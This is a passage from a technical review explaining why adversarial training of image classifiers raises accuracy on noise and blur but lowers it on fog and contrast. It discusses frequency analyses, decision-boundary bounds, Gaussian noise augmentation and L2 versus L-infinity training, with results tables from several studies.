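Other ways of making the network less sensitive also lower accuracy on fog and contrast. In the experiments of Kireev and colleagues, gradient regularisation, which penalises a loss that changes steeply with the input, lowered accuracy to 83.1% on fog and 68.1% on contrast. Gaussian augmentation of every training image lowered it further, to 71.5% and 58.4%. AdvProp, with its separate normalisation, avoided nearly all of the drop on fog, reaching 88.2%, but its accuracy on contrast still fell to 68.6%.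 It also gained less on noise, with 77.0% accuracy on Gaussian noise compared with 83.4% for L2 training at radius 0.1.

Ford and colleagues broke both losses down by severity for the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

| Severity | Contrast, ordinary | Contrast, 8/255 | Fog, ordinary | Fog, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7% | 86.7% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
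| 2 | 94.2% | 84.6% | 94.8% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 82.1% | 94.0% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 92.5% | 76.4% | 91.7% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 55.3% | 76.6% | 44.2% |

At the lowest severity, adversarial training lowers accuracy on contrast and fog by about eight points each, roughly the same as this network's loss on clean images. At the highest severity, it lowers accuracy by 30 points on contrast and 32 on fog. On most corruptions, adversarial training instead helps more as severity increases.

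It is uncertain whether adversarial training lowers accuracy on contrast, averaged over severities, by 5 points or 15, because two papers report different baselines. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) report 82.3% for their ordinary network, while Ford and colleagues report 92.2% for theirs. Both papers report 77.0% for the adversarially trained network. For fog, they agree on a loss of 17 to 18 points.

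In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that L-infinity adversarial training could greatly reduce accuracy on the larger images of ImageNet-C, again especially on fog and contrast.

### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues proposed that spatial frequency explains why adversarial training helps so much with noise but hurts so much with fog. A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and carry broad shapes and shading, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and carry fine texture and sharp edges. Natural images have most of their energy (the sum of the squared wave strengths) at low frequencies.

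According to Yin and colleagues, adversarial training makes a network rely more on low frequencies and ignore high ones. The network should then be more robust to corruptions that mainly alter high frequencies, and less robust to those that mainly alter low ones.

The frequencies that each corruption affects were measured on the CIFAR-10 validation set by subtracting each original image from its corrupted version, taking the Fourier transform of the difference, and averaging the strength of each frequency over all images. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency energy than a natural image. Blur removes fine detail, so its difference also has a large share of high-frequency energy. Fog and contrast changes have most of their energy at low frequencies.

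For contrast, simple arithmetic gives the same answer. Lowering the contrast of an image x moves every pixel value towards the average value m, so that only a fraction c of its distance from m remains. The difference from the original is

$$m + c\,(x-m) - x = -(1-c)\,(x-m)$$

This is a faint negative of the image itself, so it has the same mostly low-frequency spectrum as the image.

The next step was to test how sensitive a network is to each frequency. Yin and colleagues added a single wave to each test image:

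$$\tilde{x}_{i,j} = x + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here U is a wave pattern of frequency (i, j) with an L2 norm of 1, v is the strength of the change, and r is randomly +1 or −1. On CIFAR-10 they set v to 4 and measured the error rate over 1,000 test images for each frequency. A heat map of these error rates, with the lowest frequencies at the centre, shows which frequencies cause the network to make the most errors.

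The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network, whose accuracy figures match those of the 8/255 network in the study by Ford and colleagues, made far fewer errors at high frequencies but more at the very lowest. A network trained with Gaussian augmentation showed a similar pattern. The result was the same with noise that covered a whole band of frequencies and was scaled to an L2 norm of 8. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two when this noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but a much higher error rate when it contained only high frequencies.

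These heat maps show that adversarial training changes a network's sensitivity, but not that this change causes the gains and losses on corruptions. Yin and colleagues ran a more useful experiment for testing the cause. Instead of using adversarial training, they trained one network with a filter in front of it that removed high frequencies and another with a filter that removed low ones.

| Corruption | No filter | High frequencies removed | Low frequencies removed |
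|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% | 47.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% | 53.7% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 60.0% | 36.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 78.1% |

Removing high frequencies affected accuracy in the same pattern as adversarial training, raising it on blur and noise and lowering it on fog and contrast. Removing low frequencies lowered accuracy on all five corruptions, but much more on noise and blur than on fog and contrast.

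Finally, Yin and colleagues gave each corruption a single number, the share of its energy at high frequencies:

$$\text{high-frequency share} = \frac{\lVert H(C(x)-x)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(x)-x\rVert^2}$$

C(x) is the corrupted image, and H is a filter that removes the lowest frequencies in either direction, keeping 27 × 27 of the 32 × 32 wave components. Noise with equal energy at every frequency would have a high-frequency share of about 0.71, because the filter keeps 729 of the 1,024 components. For each of 15 corruptions, this share was plotted against the change in accuracy relative to ordinary training. With adversarial training, Gaussian augmentation and the filter that removes high frequencies, accuracy tended to rise on corruptions with a large high-frequency share and fall on those with a small one.

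Kireev and colleagues did not analyse frequencies, but their results show the same pattern when the radius varies. Models handle the three kinds of noise, frosted glass blur and pixelation best when trained at radii of 0.15 or more, and all of these corruptions alter fine detail. Models handle fog and changes in contrast and brightness best without adversarial training.

### Where frequency falls short

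Frequency is not the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues trained networks on "fog noise", low-frequency random noise whose average energy at each frequency matches that of fog, but accuracy on real fog fell at every severity.

| Fog severity | Ordinary training | Training with fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

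As intended, the training made the network more robust to single low-frequency waves, but it didn't help with fog. Yin and colleagues suggest that natural images carry so much of their information in low frequencies that a network can't learn to ignore them the way it can learn to ignore high frequencies. Another possible reason is that a spectrum records how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up. Real fog forms a smooth veil that fades the object behind it, whereas random noise with the same spectrum doesn't fade the object.

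Brightness is a second problem for the account. Brightening an image shifts all its pixel values by a similar amount, which is a change at the lowest frequencies. Kireev and colleagues point out that it also changes CIFAR-10 images about as much in L2 norm as fog does. Yet adversarial training lowers accuracy on brightened images no more than on clean ones, both in their experiments at an L2 radius of 0.1 and in the results of Yin and colleagues.

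A later experiment separates frequency bias from adversarial training more directly. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured which frequencies a network responds to by taking the gradient of its loss with respect to the image and applying a Fourier transform to it. They grouped the result into rings of similar frequency. The sensitivity to ring k is its share of the total power:

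$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{(u,v)\,\in\,\text{ring }k} |F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{(u,v)} |F(u,v)|^2}$$

F(u, v) is the strength of the gradient at frequency (u, v), and the sums leave out the constant component. Because this measure is differentiable, training can also control it. One version of the training loss adds the shares of all medium and high frequencies, multiplied by a weight λ, to make the network respond mainly to low frequencies. Another version rewards an even spread over frequencies. The ResNet-50 networks were trained on 25 ImageNet classes and tested at the second of the five severities.

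| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Frosted glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 44.6% | 40.9% | 68.8% |
| L2 adversarial, radius 3 | 81.8% | 13.7% | 18.5% | 65.5% |
| Gaussian augmentation, σ = 0.1 | 84.8% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 55.4% |
| Low-frequency penalty, λ = 1 | 83.8% | 46.7% | 46.6% | 77.6% |
| Even-spread penalty, λ = 0.5 | 88.5% | 59.7% | 53.0% | 74.3% |

A bias towards low frequencies is not enough to cause the losses on fog and contrast. Adversarial training and the low-frequency penalty both made networks respond mostly to low frequencies, but adversarial training lowered accuracy on fog by 31 points, while the penalty raised it by 2. The test set is small because there are so few classes, so the gain of 2 points could be chance, but the loss of 31 is too large to be. Gaussian augmentation doesn't fit well with the idea that this bias causes the losses either,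 because it shifted sensitivity only slightly towards low frequencies but lowered accuracy on contrast by 14 points.

This seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' filter experiment, in which removing high frequencies lowered accuracy on both corruptions, but the methods and datasets differ. A filter deletes the fine detail, so the network can't use it even when the coarse structure has faded. The penalty only makes the network respond less strongly to small changes in that detail.

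Another explanation fits most of these results, though none of the experiments tests it directly. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences in pixel values, and fog and low contrast make the real differences in an image small. If an object is 20/255 brighter than its background and a loss of contrast reduces every difference to a fifth, the gap shrinks to 4/255. An attack with an L-infinity radius of 8/255 could erase or reverse that gap, so a network trained at that radius has learned not to depend on it. Brightening mostly preserves the differences between pixels. If this explanation is right, the accuracy losses should grow with both the training radius and the severity of the corruption, as they do.

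### Later work on the low-frequency bias

Several later studies confirm that adversarial training makes networks on CIFAR-10 depend on low frequencies. In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) measured the ratio of the constant part of the first layer's output to the varying part. It rose from about 1 to 2.0 during ordinary training and to 6.4 during adversarial training at 8/255. When they kept only the lowest 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 frequency components in the test images, the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 74.2%. In a similar test by Krishnamachari and colleagues, strong filtering cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.9% to 24.9%, but that of a network trained at an L2 radius of 1 only from 81.6% to 76.1%.

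The bias looks different on other datasets. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are most vulnerable to high-frequency attacks and adversarially trained ones to low-frequency attacks. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version with 200 classes), ordinary networks were already most vulnerable at low and medium frequencies, and adversarial training didn't reverse this. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on fog and contrast on ImageNet, so these losses don't seem to require vulnerability to switch from high to low frequencies.

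Maiya and colleagues also trained networks against attacks restricted to a band of frequencies. Training against low-frequency attacks protected a network against other low-frequency attacks. This result is compatible with that of Yin and colleagues, although Maiya and colleagues present it as a contradiction. Yin and colleagues' fog-noise network also became more robust to low-frequency waves, and it failed only on fog itself.

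Attempts to counter the bias have had some success with fog and contrast. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that a penalty pushing FGSM-trained networks towards high frequencies raised accuracy on fog and contrast but lowered it on impulse and Gaussian noise. The frequency account predicts this pattern. The opposite penalty, which favours low frequencies, gave higher accuracy than PGD training in 37 of 38 corruption tests. The account doesn't predict such a consistent advantage, although the two methods also used different attacks. *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization* (2020) also reports better results on fog, contrast and impulse noise from limiting the frequencies a network uses.

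Adding suitable variety to the training images may be simpler. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports that fine-tuning networks on images with altered contrast improved accuracy on fog, frost, brightness and some high-frequency corruptions such as noise, but reduced accuracy on blur. A low-frequency augmentation can therefore help with fog, even though fog noise did not. Yin and colleagues had similar success with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, after removing its brightness and contrast operations. Without adversarial training, it raised accuracy from 90.0% to 94.6% on fog and from 82.3% to 95.3% on contrast.

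In *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024) instead tried to improve resistance to attacks. They added a module that separates out the high-frequency part of a network's internal features and processes it again, and a penalty that keeps the network from underusing it. On CIFAR-10, this raised a wide residual network's clean accuracy from 85.2% to 85.9% and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 51.7% to 53.8%. Using more high-frequency information therefore doesn't have to make a network easier to attack.

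None of the studies that measured the bias shows how it grows with the training radius. Huang and colleagues trained only at 8/255, and Krishnamachari and colleagues and Maiya and colleagues used one radius per dataset. Zhang and colleagues varied the attack strength only in testing. Kireev and colleagues did vary the training radius, but they measured accuracy, not frequency sensitivity. The nearest evidence is their finding that accuracy on fog and contrast already falls at an L2 radius of 0.01, so whatever causes these losses begins at radii far smaller than any at which these studies measured the bias.

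## Why a small radius helps against much larger corruptions

Common corruptions change CIFAR-10 images by far more than the best training radius. Kireev and colleagues measured the average L2 distance between clean and corrupted test images for all 15 corruptions at each of five severities. Of the 75 averages, only that for the mildest defocus blur is below 1, and the largest is 12.95. Their mean is about 5, or 50 times the best L2 radius of 0.1.

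| Corruption | Distance, severity 1 | Distance, severity 5 | Mean of five severities | Change in accuracy from training at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 2.98 | 1.6 | +3.3 points |
| JPEG | 1.59 | 2.38 | 2.0 | +10.9 |
| Pixelation | 1.25 | 3.04 | 2.1 | +13.2 |
| Shot noise | 1.67 | 5.13 | 3.4 | +26.3 |
| Motion blur | 2.40 | 4.97 | 3.9 | +3.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.19 | 5.34 | 4.0 | +36.3 |
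| Zoom blur | 3.04 | 5.40 | 4.2 | +6.3 |
| Frosted glass blur | 4.70 | 6.28 | 5.3 | +20.6 |
| Impulse noise | 3.08 | 8.20 | 5.6 | +23.6 |
| Elastic transformation | 7.37 | 4.76 | 6.1 | +2.5 |
| Contrast | 2.80 | 9.51 | 6.5 | −12.9 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 10.20 | 6.8 | −11.0 |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 12.95 | 7.1 | −1.3 |
| Snow | 2.92 | 12.17 | 7.3 | +3.8 |
| Frost | 6.86 | 10.26 | 9.8 | +6.3 |

Adversarial training protects against attacks only slightly larger than its training radius. Surprisingly, training at a radius of 0.1 still improves robustness to corruptions 50 times as large. The size of a corruption also poorly predicts how much adversarial training helps. It helps far more with Gaussian noise than with motion blur, although both move images by nearly the same distance on average.

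Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS distance tracks the difficulty of most corruptions more closely than L2 distance does. LPIPS compares the internal activations that two images produce in a trained network. At the highest severity, fog does much more harm than brightness, and its LPIPS distance is larger (0.33 versus 0.13), but its L2 distance is smaller.

### Noise and a flat decision boundary

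Ford and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain the link between small attacks and large noise. The classifier's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, is a plane. Everything on the far side of the plane is an error, so the error set is a half-space.

Suppose that a correctly classified image lies at an L2 distance d from the plane, and that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each of its n pixel values. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane matters, because moving parallel to the plane brings the image no closer to an error. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The error rate in noise, μ, is the probability that this number exceeds d:

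$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The number of pixels, n, does not appear in the formula, although the length of the noise is typically about σ√n.

In an example from Ford and colleagues, a linear classifier makes errors on 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, from the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, from the image, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. With only three pixel values, a typical noisy copy would be about 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

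The formula also gives the error rate for a known distance. If the boundary is at a distance of 0.1, noise with σ = 0.1 causes an error 15.9% of the time. Moving the boundary out to 0.2 cuts this to 2.3%, which prevents about six in seven errors, even though the move is only 0.1 and the noise has a length of 5.54. Another 0.1 would reduce the error rate by only about two more percentage points, so the first small increases in distance matter most.

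The benchmark includes noise of this strength. Dividing the table's distances for Gaussian noise by √3,072 gives standard deviations of about 0.04 at the lowest severity and 0.10 at the highest.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar rule for a single random direction. To change a linear classifier's prediction, a random change must typically be about √n times as long as the shortest change that would. For CIFAR-10 this factor is about 55. If the boundary is 0.1 away, a random change must therefore typically be about 5.5 long to cross it, which is close to the average size of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

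Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise strength at which the network made errors on 1% of noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error, though PGD can miss closer errors and so overestimate the distance. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results were close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network differed most, with errors further away than the formula predicted from its performance in noise.

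The fit can be much rougher for a single image. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest error of this kind is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD targeting the poodle class found one at 0.189. When the attack allowed any wrong class, PGD found an error at only 0.024.

### A bound for boundaries of any shape

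The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem about the Gaussian distribution, makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Let μ again be the error rate on noisy copies of an image, and let ε* be the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. If μ is below one half, then

$$\varepsilon^{*} \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The two sides are equal when the error set is a half-space, so no other shape with the same error rate in noise can keep the typical noisy image further from an error. If the median distance to an error is at least 0.2 at σ = 0.1, the error rate must be 2.3% or less.

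Ford and colleagues estimated this median distance by attacking 1,000 noisy copies of each test image with 200-step PGD. All five networks they tested were already close to the bound. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the median distance mainly by reducing errors on noisy images.

However, the theorem concerns distances from noisy images, while adversarial training is meant to keep errors away from clean ones. A network could be right everywhere within 0.2 of a clean image but wrong everywhere beyond that, and so misclassify practically every noisy copy. The theorem does not rule this out, so it does not prove that a small training radius must help against noise. That conclusion depends on the decision boundary being roughly flat.

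### Where the half-space account fails

It is hard to say how flat the boundary must be. Fawzi and colleagues extended their √n rule to curved boundaries by requiring that large balls fit against the boundary from both sides. For an error 0.1 away from a CIFAR-10 image, these balls would need a radius of at least 1,500, but the cube of valid images is only 55 from corner to corner. The rule still described the deep networks in their experiments well, so the condition is probably much stricter than necessary.

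A network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is a clear exception. Mądry and colleagues had trained it against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. Ford and colleagues found that its accuracy was 78.2% in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network, and 27.5% in pepper noise, compared with 81.4%. On clean digits, the two networks' accuracy differed by less than a percentage point.

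The likely reason is that the network had learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. A change to a pixel then has a large effect if it crosses the threshold and almost none otherwise. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 raises a black pixel by more than 0.3 about 16% of the time. Thresholding works on MNIST because its images are nearly black and white, so a network has less opportunity to use it on photographs.

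Most of the benchmark's corruptions aren't random noise at all. For noise that is correlated across pixels, the same argument applies to a linear classifier if σ is replaced by the standard deviation along the one direction that leads to the boundary. If w is a vector of length 1 in that direction and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, the error rate becomes

$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

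*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the √n rule to these types of noise, but assumes that the linear classifier's weights are random. A trained network's weights depend on the structure of images, and so do the effects of fog and blur. These corruptions can therefore move an image much further towards the boundary than random noise of the same length.

Even a little freedom to choose the direction of a change greatly reduces the size needed to cross the decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues considered an attacker who can search for the worst change within a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. The change needs to be only √(n/m) times the distance to the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, this factor is 10 if the subspace has 1% of the input dimensions, compared with 55 for a purely random change.

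The half-space account therefore works best for the gains on the three noise corruptions, which make up about two-thirds of the total gain at a radius of 0.1. Kireev and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism may apply to the other corruptions, but they do not test this directly.

### Training on random noise

If a small radius helps mainly by making a network more robust to noise, it might seem simpler to train on noise directly. Gaussian augmentation does this without any attack. The two methods minimise different losses for each image:

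$$\text{Gaussian augmentation:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\ell(x+\delta)\big] \;\approx\; \text{average of } \ell(x+\delta) \text{ over } \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sigma\sqrt{n}$$

$$\text{Adversarial training:}\quad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta)$$

The first loss is an average over a sphere, because the length of Gaussian noise hardly varies in so many dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images and σ = 0.05, the average length is 2.77, and about 95% of samples have lengths between 2.70 and 2.84. A low average loss on this sphere does not guarantee a low loss on the images inside it, including the clean image at its centre. In adversarial training, the loss is the maximum over a ball, so if it is low, the loss is low everywhere in the ball.

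Kireev and colleagues showed that this difference matters in practice. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0 to 0.1 to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and measured the average loss of four networks. The network trained only on images with noise of σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss when the test noise was just below 0.05. Its loss was higher in stronger noise, as expected, but also in weaker noise and on clean images. The researchers call this σ-overfitting because the network has adapted to one strength of noise.

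Adding noise to only half of the images in each training batch greatly reduced the problem. The network trained with L2 attacks at radius 0.1 didn't have it. Kireev and colleagues suggest that the size of the perturbations may explain the difference, since noise with a length of 2.77 moves a training image much further from the original than an attack at radius 0.1 does. They also see a resemblance to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network adapts to one kind of attack, but leave open how the two are related.

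The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10-C, each with the best noise strength, penalty weight or radius the researchers found for it. It also gives separate averages for the three noise corruptions and the other twelve.

| Training of the ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Three noise corruptions | Other twelve | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 52.9% | 80.1% | 74.6% |
| Gradient regularisation | 93.4% | 69.6% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
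| Gaussian noise on all images, σ = 0.05 | 92.5% | 84.6% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Gaussian noise on half, σ = 0.1 | 93.2% | 89.8% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| L2 adversarial, radius 0.1 | 93.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% | 83.4% |

Adversarial training beats Gaussian augmentation by 2.9 points when the augmentation adds noise to all training images, but loses by 1.6 points when it adds noise to only half of them. Almost all of that 1.6-point lead comes from the three noise corruptions in the test, where Gaussian augmentation has an advantage because it trains on one of them. Without those three, the methods are practically level, at 83.9% for Gaussian augmentation of half the images and 83.8% for adversarial training.

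Training with noise on all images greatly lowered accuracy on fog and contrast, and it also lowered accuracy on three of the four kinds of blur. Accuracy fell from 79.1% with ordinary training to 72.0% on motion blur, and from 83.8% to 78.8% on defocus blur. With noise on only half of the images, these accuracies rose to 82.2% and 86.5%. Kireev and colleagues attribute the improvement to the clean images in each batch. A blurred image has even less fine detail than a clean one, so it probably differs especially strongly from the training images when all of them are noisy.

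Ford and colleagues also tried varying the noise strength, drawing a new σ for each image between 0 and an upper limit. On their slightly different set of corruptions, a limit of 0.1 gave an average accuracy of 81.2%, compared with 76.3% for ordinary training and 80.9% for adversarial training at 8/255. A limit of 0.4 gave only 74.7%, so varying the strength doesn't help if much of the noise is too strong.

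More recent studies also support mixing clean and noisy images, or different kinds of noise. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that adding noise to only 5% of CIFAR-10 training images greatly reduced the loss on noisy test images. Noise with σ = 0.1 or 0.3 gave the best balance between performance on clean and noisy images, while σ = 0.5 gave worse results on both.

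In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* (2023), Siedel, Shao and colleagues trained networks on images with random changes of limited size in various norms. For CIFAR-100, they report the average error rate on corrupted images with and without the noise corruptions. The averages include the benchmark's four extra corruptions, so 15 corruptions remain after noise is excluded.

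| Random changes in training | Clean error | Error, all 19 corruptions | Error, 15 without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| L2 size up to 1 | 24.8% | 48.9% | 45.7% |
| L2 size up to 2.5 | 29.0% | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| Mixture of three norms and many sizes | 26.0% | 39.3% | 41.8% |

With L2 noise alone, stronger noise helped only against other noise. The mixture also reduced errors on the remaining corruptions by more than four points. Because the mixture varied both the size and the type of noise, the experiment can't separate σ-overfitting from overfitting to one type of noise. It does show that training on random changes, without an attack, can help against corruptions other than noise if the changes are varied enough.

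### Why penalising the gradient is not enough

For a sufficiently small radius, adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the gradient of the loss. Let g be this gradient with respect to the pixels of an image x, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. A step of length ε along the gradient changes the loss to

$$\ell\!\left(x+\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right) \approx\; \ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{g^{\top}Hg}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}$$

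When ε is tiny, the last term is negligible, leaving the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the length of the gradient. Gradient regularisation adds such a penalty directly, and Gaussian augmentation also becomes a gradient penalty when the noise is weak enough. If adversarial training worked only by reducing the slope of the loss at the clean image, gradient regularisation with a well-chosen weight should work about as well.

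Kireev and colleagues conclude that gradient regularisation cannot explain the gains from either adversarial training or Gaussian augmentation. With a tuned weight, gradient regularisation reached only 78.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (78.8% in another table in their paper), compared with 83.4% for L2 adversarial training. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 93.4% and 93.6% respectively, so a larger loss of clean accuracy can't account for the gap.

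The reason is probably curvature, since a network's loss can have a small gradient at the clean image and still rise steeply a short distance away. Gradient regularisation doesn't account for this rise, but adversarial training does because it measures the loss at the altered image. If so, a radius of 0.1 is already too large for the linear approximation, even though it is tiny compared with the corruptions. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.01, where the approximation should be more accurate, reached 78.2%, almost the same as gradient regularisation.

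### Noise training and adversarial training in PRBench

*PRBench* compares the two approaches on random noise with more recent networks, though at the security radius of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the predictions of a ResNet-18 trained with PGD stayed correct under a larger share of random changes than those of networks trained on uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise limited to the same 8/255 per pixel value. The share was estimated from 100 samples per image.

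The score leaves out images that the network misclassifies without noise, which favours PGD training because its clean accuracy is about ten points lower. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives an estimate for all test images, assuming noise never corrects a wrong answer. The table gives these estimates for tests with Gaussian noise, where the radius is the largest change to any pixel value.

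| Training | Clean accuracy | Score at 0.08 | Score at 0.12 | All images at 0.08 | All images at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 61.9% | 30.6% | 58.7% | 29.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 92.2% | 70.5% | 86.1% | 65.8% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 83.8% | 96.7% | 91.5% | 81.0% | 76.7% |

Over all images, Gaussian noise training is about five points more accurate than PGD training at a noise level of 0.08, but 11 points less accurate at 0.12. Both noise levels are well above the training limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. PGD training loses little accuracy as the noise gets stronger, which fits the idea that a larger distance to the decision boundary protects against random changes far outside the training ball. But this protection makes up for the lower clean accuracy only when the noise is strong.

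Neither method was tuned for corruptions here. The PGD radius is much larger than the one that works best on CIFAR-10-C, and the training noise is weaker than the noise that worked best in Kireev and colleagues' experiments. The test also covers only noise, not blur, weather or digital corruptions.

Noise training took 3 seconds per pass through the data instead of 30, but it gave almost no protection against attacks. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the network trained on uniform noise had 0% accuracy, while the PGD-trained network had 46.3%. This is unsurprising given the half-space formula. Uniform noise of up to 8/255 has a standard deviation of about 0.018, so a network could make errors on only 1% of noisy copies and still have an error at an L2 distance of about 0.04 from the clean image, while an attack at 8/255 can move the image by up to 1.74.

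## What the choice between L2 and L-infinity changes

An L2 attack and an L-infinity attack use the same gradient but spend their budget differently. For a small change δ, the loss rises by roughly g·δ, the sum over all pixel values of the gradient times the change. The largest rise that each ball allows is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} g\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2,\qquad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} g\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1$$

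where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. In the L2 case, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that g·δ is at most the product of the two lengths, and it reaches that value when δ points along g. In the L-infinity case, each pixel value can add at most ε times the size of its own gradient entry. It adds that much by moving the full distance ε in the direction that raises the loss, and the total is ε times the L1 norm.

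Suppose an image has four pixel values and the gradient is (5, 1, −1, 3), which has an L2 norm of 6 and an L1 norm of 10. The table compares an L2 attack of radius 0.06 with an L-infinity attack of radius 0.03. Both attacks change the image by an L2 distance of 0.06.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 1 | −1 | 3 | |
| L2 change | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
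| L-infinity change | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The L2 attack mostly changes the pixel values that affect the loss most, while the L-infinity attack changes every pixel value by the same amount, including those that hardly affect the loss.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves the general rule for all such norms. It also shows that training on small attacks amounts to penalising the matching norm of the gradient, which is L2 for L2 attacks and L1 for L-infinity attacks. Gradient regularisation gives weaker results, which suggests that this penalty isn't the whole effect of adversarial training at the radii that work best.

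The two penalties favour different networks. If one network has the gradient (6, 0, 0, 0) and another has (3, 3, 3, 3), both gradients have an L2 norm of 6, so the L2 attack above raises the loss by 0.36 in each. The L-infinity attack raises it by 0.18 in the first and 0.36 in the second. For the same L2 norm, L-infinity training therefore penalises a weak response to many pixels much more than a steep response to a few.

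*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) studies this difference in an artificial task with two classes. One strong feature is +1 or −1 and usually matches the class. The other n features are weak, each drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and mean ±α/√n, where the sign depends on the class. With α = 2 and n = 3,072, the mean is ±0.036, so a single weak feature is nearly useless, but the sum of the weak features identifies the class 97.7% of the time.

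Cancelling the strong feature takes a change of size 1 in any norm. Cancelling the weak features means shifting each by 0.036, a change with an L-infinity norm of 0.036, an L2 norm of 2 and an L1 norm of 111. A classifier that must withstand L-infinity attacks should therefore use the strong feature, and one that must withstand L1 attacks should use the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for suitable small radii, any classifier's average error under the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than guessing.

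Tramèr and Boneh's proof doesn't extend to the pair L2 and L-infinity. In L2, canceling either kind of feature takes a perturbation of similar size (1 and 2 in the example), so L2 training is less likely to discard either kind. They also warn that the task is far simpler than real data. Still, their result suggests that L-infinity training on photographs may discard useful cues, many of which are faint and cover a large area.

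### Converting a radius from one norm to the other

The radii 0.06 and 0.03 in the example were chosen to give changes of equal length. The same conversion works for any number n of pixel values. If every value moves by ε, the L2 length of the change is

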